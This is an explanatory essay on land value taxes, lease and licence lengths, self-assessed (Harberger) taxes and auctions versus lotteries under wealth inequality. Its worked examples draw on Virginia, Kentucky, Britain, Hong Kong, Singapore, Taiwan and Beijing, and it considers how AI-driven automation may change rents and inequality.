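Two American states passed laws in April 2026 that let more cities try split rates, according to *Two States Pass Land Value Tax Enabling Legislation* in Progress and Poverty, a newsletter that campaigns for the tax. Virginia added Charlottesville, Falls Church, Fredericksburg and Newport News to its list of authorised cities. The eight cities now on the list have about 7% of the state's people (Progress and Poverty, *BOOM*). They can't set the rate on buildings to zero, as Altoona did (LegiList, *HB 282*, 2026).

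Kentucky's law lets Louisville's council tax land and buildings separately in the old city area. It passed as part of a long bill on the powers of local government, and the legislature overrode the governor's veto the next day. One resident, Jackson Arnold, did much of the groundwork. He persuaded the council to help him get the city's unpublished property valuations, then found a bill that could include the proposal.

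By mid-2026 the new laws permitting a land value tax had not led any city to adopt one, according to *The 2026 State Land Value Tax Enablement Wave (New York, Virginia, Kentucky)*, a page by supporters of the tax. McCaffrey (2026) reported in *Falls Church leaders consider different tax rates for land and buildings* that a Falls Church council committee was only beginning to consider split rates in October, and that its chair wanted to approach the change "very carefully".

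### Britain under Burnham

Andy Burnham, who became British prime minister in July 2026, had supported a land value tax for years, but his government has so far distanced itself from the idea. Within days of his taking office, newspapers reported that he might replace council tax, the yearly local tax on homes, and stamp duty, the tax on buying one. Officials called this "pure speculation", and Burnham said stamp duty would not change (Armstrong and Alencar, 2026).

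Property firms had complained that the rumours alone would freeze sales, and the formula shows why they might. A permanent 1% tax on site values would cut the price of the site without growth from 2,000 to about 1,670 as soon as people were sure of it. If the seller thinks the tax will never come and the buyer thinks it is likely, they won't agree on a price, and both may prefer to wait for the next Budget.

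The October Budget rejected "broad-based tax rises" (HM Treasury, *Budget 2026*, 2026) and promised regional mayors a share of income tax from April 2028 (Notes on Local Government, *Budget 2026*, 2026). If Korinek and Lockwood are right, sharing income tax ties local services to a source of revenue that AI will erode.

Burnham inherited one new property tax, a surcharge on homes worth more than £2 million, due to begin in 2028. His chancellor, John Healey, refused to extend it to homes worth £1.5 million, Armstrong (2026) reported in *Healey rules out expanding mansion tax to £1.5m homes*. The surcharge taxes buildings as well as land. The economist John Muellbauer objects that it puts homes into price bands, so a small difference in valuation can sharply raise the bill, and that it caps the tax on the most expensive homes. In *Property tax reform in England*, Muellbauer (2026) proposes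 redesigning the surcharge and cutting stamp duty at the same time. Cutting stamp duty would make it easier to move.

In late November, two of Burnham's former advisers joined MPs, economists and charities in asking for a review of council tax (Ford, 2026, *Coalition pushes Burnham for council tax overhaul*). Council tax in England is still based on what homes were worth in 1991.

### Valuing the ground under a building

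A land value tax requires a separate value for the site, but buyers pay one price for a house and its site together. A valuer can estimate what the building would cost to replace, allow for wear, and subtract the result from the sale price. If a house sells for $800,000 and the building is valued at $300,000, the site is worth $500,000. A 10% error in the building's value changes the site's value by only 6%. But if an office tower sells for $10 million and the building is valued at $9 million, the same error changes the site's value by 90%.

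Valuers can avoid this by starting with nearby sales. Plots on the same block have nearly the same location, so the recent sale of an empty lot, or of a house that the buyer knocked down, is good evidence of what the land under the tower is worth. Software can fit a smooth map of land prices to thousands of sales. Supporters of land taxes have built a free tool for this called OpenAVMKit, and Arnold explored what a tax shift would do in Louisville with help from their community.

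The main difficulty is that bare land is rarely sold in the middle of cities, and better software doesn't change that. A model can predict the total price of every house accurately and still divide it wrongly between site and building, and no ordinary sale would reveal the mistake. Baden-Württemberg uses rough neighbourhood averages and lets owners challenge them with a professional valuation if the true value differs by more than 30%. Errors of that size are tolerable when the tax is 0.15% a year. At 5%, overvaluing a $300,000 site by 30% would cost its owner an extra $4,500 a year, and AI would make it cheap for every owner to appeal.

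Cheaper construction would make the valuer's job easier. If robots cut the cost of the $300,000 house to $100,000, and planning rules keep the property's total price near $800,000, the site's share of the price rises from 63% to 88%. The valuer then has a smaller building cost to subtract, and an ordinary property tax becomes close to a land tax without any new law.

### Does the tax discourage the search for better uses?

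The economists Zachary Gochenour and Bryan Caplan argue that somebody has to discover what a site is good for before its value can be taxed. In their clearest example, if a heavy land tax takes the value of any oil that owners find, owners have little reason to look for it.

Suppose a search costs 300 and would reveal a use that raises a site's rent by 40 a year, which is worth 800 at 5% interest. Without a tax, the owner gains 500 by searching. If a tax takes 80% of the rent, the owner keeps only 8 a year of the increase, worth 160, so doesn't search. In this example, the search stops being worthwhile once the tax takes more than 62.5%.

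The argument is a good reason not to tax away all the rent. It is weaker against moderate rates and for city plots, whose value comes mostly from neighbours and transport that everybody can see. If valuers work from neighbouring sales, an owner who finds a clever use for one plot won't pay more tax until others copy the idea.

For oil and minerals, a government can share the cost of the search as well as the gain. Suppose a search costs 300 and adds 800 in rent. If the government takes 80% of the extra rent and refunds 80% of the cost, the owner spends 60 to gain 160 and goes ahead. Norway's oil tax works roughly like this. Korinek and Lockwood mention the same principle but caution that governments find it difficult to refund losses as fully as they tax gains.

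### Who would pay more

A split-rate tax, which taxes land at a higher rate than buildings, can fall more heavily on poorer people than on the rich. Suppose a city taxes land and buildings at 1% each, and its buildings are worth four times as much as its land. It can raise the same money by taxing land at 3% and buildings at 0.5%.

| Property | Site value | Building value | Tax at 1% on both | Tax at 3% and 0.5% |
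|---|---|---|---|---|
| City-centre car park | $1,000,000 | None | $10,000 | $30,000 |
| Typical house | $80,000 | $320,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Flat in a new luxury tower | $100,000 | $900,000 | $10,000 | $7,500 |
| Small old house near the centre | $200,000 | $100,000 | $3,000 | $6,500 |

The car park's owner pays three times as much, as the tax's supporters intend. But almost everyone with a modest home in a good location also pays more, and the bill for the old house more than doubles. The owner of a million-dollar flat pays less.

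How many such houses a city has depends on where its poorer residents live. An analysis for Richmond, Virginia, found that a shift to land taxes would tend to lower bills in poorer neighbourhoods, according to Progress and Poverty. In Detroit, where speculators hold a great deal of empty land, the city government estimated in 2023 that a shift would cut taxes for nearly all homeowners, by 17% on average, but Michigan's legislature did not pass the law the city needed to make the change. The result might differ in a city like San Francisco, where AI money is pushing up the price of land under old houses.

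Paying the revenue out equally affects how the gains are shared much more than adjusting the rates does. With a 2.5% land tax and a dividend of $2,000 per adult, a couple receives $4,000 a year and comes out ahead if their site is worth less than $160,000. A couple who rent keep the whole $4,000 at first. But if everyone has more to spend on housing and the number of homes stays the same, some of it will go to landlords as higher rent. Part of that increase then comes back through the tax.

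### Keeping the tax

Voters can repeal a land tax, and the formula implies that owners would always gain if they did. In the example without growth, abolishing a 5% tax would double the price of the site from 1,000 to 2,000. An owner who bought after the tax was introduced, and so never lost anything by it, would gain as much as one who had held the site all along. In a country where most households own their homes, many voters would therefore have a strong interest in repeal. The gain would be even larger if rents were growing fast.

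Pittsburgh's experience suggests that frequent valuations help, because bills then rise a little each year instead of all at once. An equal dividend might help more, since it gives people who own little land something to lose. In 1999 Alaska's government asked voters whether it could spend some of the oil fund's earnings on public services, and 83% said no. But since 2016, when falling oil revenue caused a budget deficit, the state has paid smaller dividends than its original formula called for.

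## How long should a claim last?

A land value tax collects part of the rent but lets owners keep their land indefinitely. A government can also limit how long a claim lasts, for example by leasing a site for thirty years or licensing a frequency for ten. A longer claim gives the holder more reason to invest but makes it harder for somebody with a better use to take over.

Suppose a shopkeeper could build an extension for 600 that would bring in an extra 100 a year for 20 years. At 5% interest that income is worth about 1,250 today, so the extension is worth building. But if the lease has seven years left and the building then goes to the landlord, the shopkeeper's share of the income is worth only about 580 today, so the shopkeeper won't build it.

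A permanent claim causes a different loss, because owners who hold out for a high price can deter buyers who would put the resource to better use. Weyl and Zhang (2021) point out in *Depreciating Licenses* that no standard licence avoids both losses.

If AI speeds up the economy, the best use of a site may change more often, which favours shorter claims. Cheap construction also favours them. If robots could build the extension for 200, the shopkeeper would go ahead with only three years left on the lease. Long claims would then matter mainly for projects that still take many years to pay off, such as a tunnel.

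### What the distant years are worth

A buyer who pays for a lease of T years gets the rent for those years only. With a first-year rent R, interest rate r and rent growth g, the lease is worth

P = R/(r − g) × [1 − ((1 + g)/(1 + r))^T]

For the site that rents for 100 a year, at 5% interest, this gives:

| Length of lease | Price with no rent growth | Price with 3% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 1,540 | 2,190 |
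| 50 years | 1,830 | 3,090 |
| 99 years | 1,980 | 4,260 |
| For ever | 2,000 | 5,000 |

Without growth, a government that sells a 99-year lease instead of permanent ownership gives up only 1% of the price, and a later government gets the site back. Growth makes the years after the lease ends worth more, so buyers pay noticeably less for a lease than for permanent ownership.

Short leases also limit the government's loss if everyone underestimates future rents. Suppose buyers expect no growth, and rents then start growing at 3% a year. A government that sold the site permanently would have received 2,000 for something worth 5,000. One that sold a thirty-year lease would have received 1,540 for something worth 2,190, and could lease the site again once the annual rent had reached about 240.

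### Hong Kong renews almost everything

Britain founded Hong Kong and modern Singapore as free ports, so officials there couldn't rely on customs duties for money. Mike Bird, an editor at The Economist, explains in Works in Progress' *The underrated economics of land with Mike Bird* that they raised it by auctioning land leases. Merchants could evade taxes on income or sales, but officials could see from a map who held each plot.

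Hong Kong's government still owns almost all the city's land. A developer pays a lump sum, called a premium, for a lease that now usually lasts 50 years, plus a small yearly rent. Developers usually pay again if they want to build more than the lease allows. *Opportunities and Risks of Capturing Land Values Under Hong Kong's Leasehold System* (Hong and Lam, 1998) treats this power to capture developers' windfalls as one of the system's two main policy tools, along with control over the land supply. By one estimate, for land leased in the 1970s, the government captured about 39% of the rise in value between 1970 and 1991.

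Lump sums are an unreliable source of income. In 2017–18, land premiums brought the Hong Kong government about HK$165 billion, more than a quarter of its revenue. For 2025–26 it expected HK$17.5 billion out of HK$688.8 billion, or 2.5%, because the property market was weak. Wu reports in *Hong Kong to reduce dependence on land sales as major income source* that the finance chief has said the city will no longer rely heavily on land sales, although some lawmakers call the money "irreplaceable".

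Relying on premiums also gives a government a reason to release land slowly. Bird's *The Land Trap* argues that Hong Kong's "high land price policy" drew money into property speculation and away from manufacturing. In 2021 the median home there cost about 23 times the median household income, according to the research group Demographia. Steep hills and protected parks explain part of the high prices.

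Since 1997, the Hong Kong government's general policy has been to extend expiring land leases for 50 years without charging another premium, rather than auction the sites again. A law that took effect in July 2024 made this routine. The government announces extensions six years before leases expire. It can refuse to extend a lease, but its first notice extended the leases on all 376 lots it covered (*Lease extension mechanism brings peace of mind to investors*, 2024). A notice in December 2025 extended the leases on 28 more lots, which expire in 2032 (*Land leases extended for 50 years*, 2025).

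Holders of extended leases pay a yearly rent of 3% of the property's rateable value, an official estimate of what it would rent for in a year. The holder of the shop that lets for 250 a year would pay 7.50 out of its site rent of 100. The extension would be worth about 1,690 to the holder.

When a lease is about to end, banks hesitate to lend on the flat and owners stop repairing it. That is a good reason to settle the matter early and offer renewal, but it doesn't justify this price. Office landlords also get the same terms as families.

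Bird thinks one of the main weaknesses of leasehold is that when many home leases end at about the same time, governments come under heavy pressure to renew them for almost nothing. Charging a yearly rent throughout the lease doesn't remove the pressure. Canberra leased land to households for a yearly rent until 1970, when Australia's prime minister abolished the rent. The Lincoln Institute of Land Policy's *Myths and Realities of Public Land Leasing* reports an estimate that this gave leaseholders A$100 million, and that opponents called it a bid for votes.

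### Singapore lets some leases run out

Singapore's government now owns about 90% of the country's land. It owned much less at independence and bought most of the rest. A 1966 law let the state "snap up land far below its market price", according to Bird's book (quoted in Dodson's 2025 review). From 1973 the law based compensation on land values from past years, and the state returned to paying full market value only in 2007.

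Singapore's government sells leases on sites by tender, usually for 99 years for homes and no more than 30 for industry. It also builds the flats in which nearly four in five residents live. Buyers of these flats get a 99-year lease and can sell it, but they may own only one such flat at a time. They can pay the mortgage from compulsory savings.

Singapore puts its land sale proceeds into its reserves, and the government can spend at most half of the expected long-term return on them. High land prices therefore add little to any one year's budget, so ministers have less reason than Hong Kong's to keep land scarce. This helps explain why Singapore's public housing is so much more affordable. Cheap land also helped, though much of its cost fell on the former landowners.

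Singapore has enforced at least one lease expiry. At the end of 2020 the state took back 191 terraced houses in the Geylang district when their 60-year leases ended, and paid the owners nothing. The country also has more than a million public flats, and leases on the oldest start to run out around 2060. In 2017 a minister warned buyers that most of these flats would eventually return to the state with no value left. A year later the government promised to offer early buyouts in some ageing estates.

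### Ten-year car permits

Singapore has had much less trouble ending claims to road space. Since 1990, registering a car there has required a ten-year permit. The government auctions permits twice a month, and all the winners in a category pay the same price. A permit for a small car sold for S$2 during the financial crisis of 2008–09 and for about S$128,000 in October 2025.

After ten years the owner must either take the car off the road or renew the permit at the average auction price of the previous three months. An owner who gives up the car early gets a refund for the unused time. If the permit cost S$100,000 and the owner scraps the car after six years, the refund is S$40,000.

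Expiry is easier to enforce for car permits than for housing because the permits run out on different dates, so there is never a large group of voters about to lose them at the same time. A ten-year-old car has also lost most of its value, whereas the site under a flat may be worth more than ever. Hong Kong could still copy the renewal price, even though flats last much longer than cars.

### Spectrum licences that expire on paper

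American mobile licences usually last ten or fifteen years, but holders expect to renew them, as Milgrom, Weyl and Zhang explain in *Redesigning Spectrum Licenses to Encourage Innovation and Investment*. Since 1996 the FCC has had to renew a television licence if the station has served the public and not seriously broken the rules, even if another applicant would do better. In 2017 it stopped accepting rival applications for mobile licences up for renewal.

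The FCC planned to sell short claims in the 3.5 GHz band, which US Navy radars also use. The licences would have lasted three years, with no promise of renewal after a second term, and each would have covered one of about 74,000 small areas. Small firms could have bought a licence for a single factory. Phone companies objected that three years was too short to recover the cost of a network, and Milgrom and his co-authors agreed that this was true of some investments. In 2018 the FCC switched to ten-year renewable licences covering whole counties.

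Other countries have also moved away from fixed expiry. Many British mobile licences have no end date, but after an initial period, often 20 years, the operator pays an annual fee based on market value. The public then receives rent, but rivals get no chance to take the frequencies. In 2025 Germany extended mobile licences that were about to expire by five years instead of auctioning them again.

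Regulators often add use-or-lose conditions to licences. Holders of the licences that America's FCC first auctioned in 2014 had to offer service to 40% of the people in their area within six years and 75% within twelve. Such conditions make some hoarding harder, but they are difficult to enforce. The FCC repeatedly extended Dish's deadlines, for example. If a regulator cancels a licence, existing customers may lose their service, and the frequencies sit idle until somebody else takes them.

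A deadline can also lead to the wrong investment. Weyl and Zhang cite evidence that fixed-term oil leases distort when companies drill. They add that officials who set investment conditions rarely know enough about each case to choose the right ones. Cheap robots would weaken such conditions, because a company could build enough masts to meet a coverage target even if it didn't want to serve the customers there.

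### Naming your own price

Under a self-assessed tax, a claim has no expiry date, but someone else can buy it at any time. Holders set a price, pay a yearly tax on it, and must sell to anyone who offers that price. Economists also call this a Harberger tax, after Arnold Harberger, who proposed it in the 1960s to get honest valuations.

Suppose a site is worth 1,000 to its holder and the tax is 5%. The chance that somebody buys it in a given year is 8% if the holder names a price of 800, 5% at 1,000 and 3% at 1,200.

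| Price named | Tax for the year | If somebody buys | Average result, compared with naming 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 40 | Holder loses 200 | 6 worse (saves 10 in tax, loses 16 on sales) |
| 1,000 | 50 | Holder neither gains nor loses | – |
| 1,200 | 60 | Holder gains 200 | 4 worse (pays 10 more in tax, gains 6 on sales) |

Here the holder does best by naming the true value. With a 2% tax, naming 1,200 would cost 4 more in tax but bring in 6 from sales, so the holder would overstate the value. With a 10% tax, naming 800 would save 20 in tax but lose 16 from sales, so the holder would understate it. Weyl and Zhang (2016), in *Ownership of the Means of Production*, prove that holders name their true value when the chance of a sale at that price equals the tax rate. Since that chance varies from site to site, no single rate leads every holder to name the true value.

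The tax also discourages investment if improvements raise the price the holder names. It halves what such an improvement is worth to the holder, just as a 5% land tax halves the price of a site, so the holder will make an improvement worth 1,000 only if it costs less than 500. Weyl and Zhang therefore suggest a tax rate of about half the rate at which similar assets now change hands. For typical assets that is about 2.5% a year, which in their model raises the value people get from assets by about 4%. Extending the tax to all capital would bring a gain of roughly 1% of national income.

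Those figures depend on a simplified model and have changed. *Property Is Another Name for Monopoly* (Posner and Weyl, 2016), written only months earlier, gave Weyl and Zhang's best rate as 5 to 10%. Still, the rule of thumb suggests that if AI doubled the rate at which assets change hands, the tax rate should double too.

### Taiwan's self-declared land values

Sun Yat-sen, the founder of the Chinese republic, wanted landowners to declare what their land was worth. The government would tax them on that value and could buy the land at the same price. Taiwan used a version of this from 1954 to 1977. *A Successful Use of Taxation to Promote Land Reform* (Brown, 1967) gives a basic tax rate of 1.5%, which rose for larger holdings.

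Most owners declared less than the market value. Chang (2012), in *Self-Assessment of Takings Compensation*, attributes this mainly to the chance of a compulsory purchase being much lower than the tax rate. For example, with a 1.5% annual tax and a 0.1% annual chance of purchase, an owner who declared land worth 1,000 at 800 would save 3 a year in tax and lose only 0.20 a year on average from a forced sale.

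Officials therefore had to check the declarations against their own estimates. According to Taiwan Today, if an owner declared a value at least 20% below the official assessment, the government could buy the land at the declared price or tax it at the assessed value. Taxing at the assessed value brought back the official valuations that self-assessment was supposed to replace.

Taiwan's experience is weaker evidence against a full Harberger tax because only the government could force a sale, and private buyers would have had more reason to look for underpriced land. But it does show that owners respond to the odds of a sale much as the theory predicts, so the tax works badly for land that few people want to buy.

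### Licences that shrink

Milgrom, Weyl and Zhang designed a depreciating licence for the 3.5 GHz band. The holder loses about 10% of its stake each year and must buy that share back to keep using the frequencies. In one version the holder sets the price, as under a Harberger tax.

In the other version, the regulator holds an auction about every three years, when the holder's stake has fallen to about 70%. Suppose the licence is worth 1,000 to the holder. If the best rival drops out at 800, the holder keeps the licence and pays 30% of 800, or 240. If the rival is willing to pay 1,300 and the holder stops bidding at 1,000, the rival pays 1,000, of which the holder gets 700 and the government 300.

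The holder has some reason to bid above 1,000, since a higher price would raise the 700. But if the rival then drops out, the holder has to buy back 30% of the licence at more than it is worth. The larger the government's share, the less the holder gains by holding out.

Weyl and Zhang (2021) prove that, in their model, the best rate is always above zero and below 100%. Under a permanent licence, the holder makes every investment worth its cost, so a small fee first deters investments that were barely worth making. It also allows some sales that the holder would have blocked by asking too much, and these can be very valuable. A small fee therefore does more good than harm. In their illustrative example, the best rate is 34% per auction and raises the total benefit by about 2%.

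The fees also rise and fall with the market value. If an AI boom triples the value of a frequency after the first sale, the government collects three times as much at later auctions, and if the value collapses, the government shares the loss. In return, bidders pay less at the first sale.

A yearly rate discourages long projects. At 10%, a holder keeps about 81% of the value of an improvement that pays off next year, but only 31% of one that pays off in ten years. Regulators could set a low rate in the first years, while the holder builds a network, and raise it later.

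### Homes, threats and fast buyers

The obvious objection to forced sales is that people are attached to their homes. If a house would sell for 1,000 but the family would not leave for less than 2,000, they must name a price of 2,000 to be safe. They then pay twice as much tax as a neighbour in an identical house who would sell for 1,000.

Posner and Weyl reply that strong attachments are uncommon and would weaken in a world where people own fewer things outright. They also point out that families would need to borrow less, as under a land value tax, and that buyers could give several months' notice. But families who love their homes would still pay extra because of that attachment. Chang, who studied compulsory purchase in detail, prefers to pay owners market value plus a bonus for homes where people have lived for a long time, according to The Volokh Conspiracy.

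Limiting the rule to commercial assets avoids most of this problem. Posner and Weyl suggest starting with newly created public licences, which would take nothing from existing owners. The think tank R Street (2019) recommends a self-assessed tax for spectrum licences.

Companies can still be threatened with a forced purchase. Suppose a phone company has ten licences and names a price of 1,000 for each, but losing any one of them would leave a gap in its network that costs it 3,000. Somebody could threaten to buy one licence and demand 1,500 to leave it alone. The company would do better to pay, since it would lose 2,000 even after receiving the 1,000 for the licence. It could protect itself by naming 3,000 for every licence, but it would then pay tax on 30,000, which may be far more than the network is worth.

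Milgrom and his co-authors would let the company combine its licences and set a single price for the whole network. This removes the threat, but a newcomer who wants to serve one town would then have to buy all ten licences. The regulator must therefore decide how much a holder may bundle, again weighing secure networks against easy entry.

AI would make out-of-date prices riskier. If news about rents raised a site's value from 2,000 to 5,000 overnight, a buyer's software could buy the site at the old price before the holder had updated it. Holders could use their own software, but then a large gain or loss would depend on whose program was faster. Depreciating licence auctions avoid this race because bidders set the price on the day of the auction. Weyl and Zhang suggest letting the holder match the winning bid.

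Underinvestment is harder to fix. Posner and Weyl propose tax deductions for improvements, which officials could check with sensors and photographs. A new roof is easier to check than years of careful management. Underinvestment matters less for spectrum, because much of the investment is in studios, software and customers that a company can keep when it moves to another frequency.

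## Do prices still pick the right user when wealth is very unequal?

How much a person bids depends on how much they want something and how little they would miss the money. Among people of similar means, the highest bidder is usually the one who wants the thing most. If one bidder is a thousand times richer than the rest, that bidder may win even if others want it more.

Suppose Ann and Bo want the same site. Ann would gain 10 units of wellbeing from it, and she values $1,000 at one unit. Bo would gain only 1 unit, but he is so rich that he values $1 million at one unit. Ann would pay up to $10,000, and Bo up to $1 million. In a second-price auction, Bo wins and pays $10,000, which lowers his wellbeing by a hundredth of a unit.

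| Rule | Ann's gain | Bo's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auction, and the money leaves their world | 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Auction, and they split the money equally | 5 | 0.995 | 5.995 |
| Lottery without resale (average) | 5 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| Lottery with resale at $10,000 (average) | 5 | 0.995 | 5.995 |
| Gift of the site to Ann, without resale | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Auction, and Ann gets all the money | 10 | 0.99 | 10.99 |

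The auction can give the worst result or the best one, depending on who gets the $10,000. Splitting the money equally does exactly as well as a lottery with resale, because Ann values $5,000 as much as an even chance of winning a site she can sell for $10,000.

The example assumes that each extra dollar is worth the same to a given person, though Ann's tenth $1,000 would matter less to her than her first. The example also compares one person's wellbeing with another's, which many economists are reluctant to do. But anyone who thinks $1,000 matters more to a poor family than to a billionaire is already making that comparison.

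### Equal rations or a market price

In *Is the Price System or Rationing More Effective?*, the economist Martin Weitzman (1977) compared selling a good at a market price with giving everyone the same ration. He studied goods such as basic food, shelter and medical care, which a society may want to distribute by need regardless of income.

Suppose four households share 40 cubic metres of water a month. Two need 12 each and two need 8 each, and each pair has one rich household and one poor one. At the market price, the rich households buy more than they need and the poor ones buy less.

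| Household | Need | Equal ration | Market price, large income gap | Market price, small income gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich, large need | 12 | 10 | 17 | 13 |
| Rich, small need | 8 | 10 | 13 | 9 |
| Poor, large need | 12 | 10 | 7 | 11 |
| Poor, small need | 8 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| Average squared error | | 4 | 25 | 1 |

With the large income gap, a rich household with a small need gets nearly twice as much water as a poor household with a large one, and the equal ration comes closer to what people need. With the small gap, the price does better. Weitzman's general formula for the advantage of the price over the ration is

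V(need) − B² × p² × V(worth of a dollar)

V is the variance, a measure of how much something differs between people, p is the market price, and B is how strongly purchases respond to that price. Prices do better than rations when needs differ a lot, but large differences in income weaken that advantage and can reverse it. The price is squared, so doubling it quadruples the error due to unequal incomes if nothing else changes. The case for rationing is therefore stronger for homes in an expensive city than for bread.

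Officials can't observe need directly, but they can observe purchases. Weitzman showed that the price does better if the variance of purchases across the whole population is less than twice the variance among people with the same income. In the example, the variance among people with the same income is 4, so the threshold is 8. The variance across the whole population is 29 with the large income gap and 5 with the small one.

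Weitzman left the money that buyers pay out of his analysis, and warned that how it is used "might just be the most relevant consideration of all". Economists often defend prices by arguing that the winners could compensate the losers, but Weitzman replied that they practically never do.

### When should a public agency give things away?

An agency can't divide a single site into equal rations, so the alternative to a price is often a lottery. Even if poorer people tend to bid less, the agency can't help them by favouring low bidders, because everyone would then bid low. Condorelli (2013), in *Market and non-market mechanisms for the optimal allocation of scarce resources*, proved that when need falls as willingness to pay rises, an agency does best to ignore bids and use what it can observe, such as age. It should draw lots among people whose observable traits are the same.

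One of Condorelli's examples is flu vaccine. A dose prevents more infections if it goes to somebody who meets many people at work. Such people probably earn less than average, so an auction would tend to send the vaccine to people who would spread the flu less. But if the people an agency wants to reach are also the ones willing to pay most, it should hold an auction even if it doesn't care about raising money.

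Condorelli concludes that an agency should ban resale whenever it is right to draw lots, yet resale raised the total in Ann and Bo's case. The results differ because the agency's goals differ. An agency that wants the vaccine to reach a cashier fails when the cashier sells the dose to a banker, but the sale helps if the goal is to make the cashier better off.

*Redistributive Allocation Mechanisms* (Akbarpour, Dworczak and Kominers, 2023) compares the social value of a dollar in each person's hands with the value of a dollar of revenue, which depends on the best use the government can make of it. The paper finds two reasons to charge less than the market price.

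The first arises when the government can identify a needy group but can't easily pay its members cash, perhaps because voters would object. Suppose members would pay anything from 1 to 2 for a basic home, and a dollar is worth the same to each of them. If a dollar is worth 10% more in their hands than as government revenue, the paper's formula implies that the government should draw lots for the worst 47% of the homes and charge for the rest. If a dollar is worth a third more, the government should give all the homes away.

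The second reason applies even when the government can pay cash, as long as it can't tell who within the group is poor. A low bid is then a sign that the bidder may be poor. A low-priced lottery for the lowest-quality homes attracts the people who would bid least, while others pay for something better. In the paper's worked example, the group splits the revenue equally, and the best proportion to allocate by lottery rises and then falls as inequality grows.

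| Worth of a dollar to the lowest bidder, compared with the group's average | Best share to allocate by lottery |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 0% |
| 4 times | about 20% |
| 11 times | about 16% |
| 101 times | about 4% |

The share falls again at the bottom of the table because nearly all the concern there is for a few very poor people, and almost everyone else matters mainly as a source of money for them. Extreme inequality can therefore be a reason to sell more at the market price, provided the poorest get their share of the proceeds.

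For spectrum and oil leases, Akbarpour and colleagues favour auctions, because a dollar is probably worth more in the public budget than in the hands of a bidding firm. They add that the government might hold back some supply to raise more money. Holding back supply is riskier for phone licences, because their model leaves out phone customers.

*Redistribution through markets* (Dworczak, Kominers and Akbarpour, 2021) studies trade between private owners and buyers, as with most land. If sellers are much poorer than buyers, the best policy is to tax sales and pay the proceeds to the sellers. If the inequality is among the buyers, a price cap with rationing can be better than a free market. *Topping Up and Optimal Redistribution* (2026) finds that a free public option becomes worthwhile once a dollar is worth more in consumers' hands, on average, than in the public budget.

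### Car plates in Beijing and Shanghai

Beijing and Shanghai both limit the number of new cars to reduce traffic jams and smog. Shanghai auctions number plates every month, while Beijing has given them away by lottery since January 2011, and winners may not transfer them. In Shanghai the average winning bid passed 92,000 yuan in March 2013, more than the price of many small cars. In Beijing the chance of winning fell from 9.4% in the first draw to under 0.2% by the end of 2019, according to *The Welfare Cost of Beijing's Lottery Policy* (Qin, Quan and colleagues, 2023).

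In *Better Lucky Than Rich?*, the economist Shanjun Li (2018) estimated what the lottery cost Beijing. Nobody there pays for a plate, so Li had to estimate what people would have paid. An earlier draft (Li 2014) describes the method. Li used monthly sales of 1,769 car models in Beijing, Shanghai, Nanjing and Tianjin from 2008 to 2012, along with a survey of buyers' incomes. Nanjing and Tianjin did not limit plates in those years. Li assumed that sales in all four cities would have followed the same trend without limits, and used this to estimate how much different households value a new car, and therefore a plate.

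Beijing's lottery for car license plates caused a welfare loss of 30 billion yuan (nearly $5 billion) in 2012, because many plates went to people who valued them little. An auction would also have raised nearly 20 billion yuan, more than the city spent on subsidies for public transport.

Pollution narrows the auction's advantage over the lottery, because people who bid more for plates tend to drive more and buy cars that burn more fuel. Suppose one driver would pay 100 for a plate and cause 90 of harm to others, and another would pay 60 and cause 30. An auction gives the plate to the first driver, for a net benefit of 10, although giving it to the second would produce a net benefit of 30. In Li's draft, the lottery's advantage in reducing such harm was worth 7 billion yuan, which offset only about a sixth of the 43 billion lost by giving plates to the wrong people. These figures have probably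 changed, since the published total is lower than the draft's.

Qin and colleagues reached a similar total by a different method. They asked 937 people who had entered the lottery what they would bid in an imaginary auction, and estimated that switching from the lottery to an auction would bring a gain of about 32 billion yuan. Nobody had to pay their bid, so the answers may be unreliable, but it is reassuring that the two estimates are close.

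Because the odds are long, households join the lottery at least four years earlier, on average, than they would want a car if there were no limit, according to *The Dynamic Efficiency in Resource Allocation*. They then compete with people who need a car now, much as homesteaders once settled land before it was worth farming. Early entry accounts for more than half of the lottery's total cost. Early winners cannot legally sell their plates to people who need a car sooner, but some do anyway. CKGSB's *Restrictions on new car purchases* reports illegal sales of Beijing plates for as much as $33,000.

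However, Li's estimate and the survey both count a yuan as worth the same to everyone. By the same method, the site would be worth $1 million if Bo got it and $10,000 if Ann did, so a lottery between them would lose $495,000 on average. The Beijing studies therefore show that the lottery wastes a lot of money that the city could have shared, but they can't show that an auction alone would leave people better off.

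Who gains would depend on how the city used the revenue. In 2012 Beijing's highest income group made up less than 4% of households but more than 20% of new car buyers. If the city shared 20 billion yuan a year equally among its roughly seven million households, each would get about 2,900 yuan, including those that never wanted a car.

In a 2013 survey of 800 Beijing residents, nearly 70% wanted to change the city's lottery for car licence plates. Of those, only 7.7% wanted a pure auction, while 41.5% preferred a mixture of auction and lottery. Tianjin and Hangzhou introduced such mixtures in 2014. These resemble the combination of a low-priced lottery and higher prices that Akbarpour and colleagues recommend for housing.

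### If automation concentrates wealth

The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same income, to 1, when one person has it all. For American incomes before redistribution it is 0.42, and Trammell and Patel think full automation could raise it to around 0.95. With incomes that unequal, bids for homes would be a very poor measure of need.

Unequal wealth would also distort auctions between firms, because a firm's bid depends on what its customers can pay. Suppose a nursery could earn 10,000 a year on a site by serving fifty ordinary families, while a private helipad could earn 50,000 from one very rich customer. The helipad operator would outbid the nursery, even if both firms were equally well run and could borrow on the same terms.

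Sharing the revenue can reverse this. Imagine a town with one site for sale and 100 residents, 98 like Ann and two like Bo. The two rich residents bid the price up to $1 million. If the town divides the money equally, each resident gets $10,000, as much as the site was worth to Ann. Each of the 98 poorer residents gains 10 units, whereas a lottery without resale benefits only the winner.

This result depends on the two rich bidders competing. If they agree not to, the price drops to $10,000 and everyone's share to $100. Such agreements are easier when only a few people can afford to bid. People also can't use their share to buy a place in the town if the rich have bought every site. Cheap goods would let a family buy more with a $10,000 share, but a family that needs to live near a relative might prefer the home.

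### Caps and reserved shares

A cap limits how much one person can hold. Suppose a town has ten plots and ten residents, nine like Ann and one like Bo. Bo gains 1 unit from his first plot and only 0.05 from each extra one, but he would still pay up to $50,000 for each extra plot. Without a cap, he outbids everyone for all ten plots and pays the highest losing bid, $10,000, for each.

With a cap of one plot per person, there are exactly enough plots for everyone, so the price falls to zero and each of the other nine gains 10 units. Without the cap, they would gain just as much if the town divided Bo's $100,000 equally. The cap is a useful alternative to these payments if people doubt that the government would make them.

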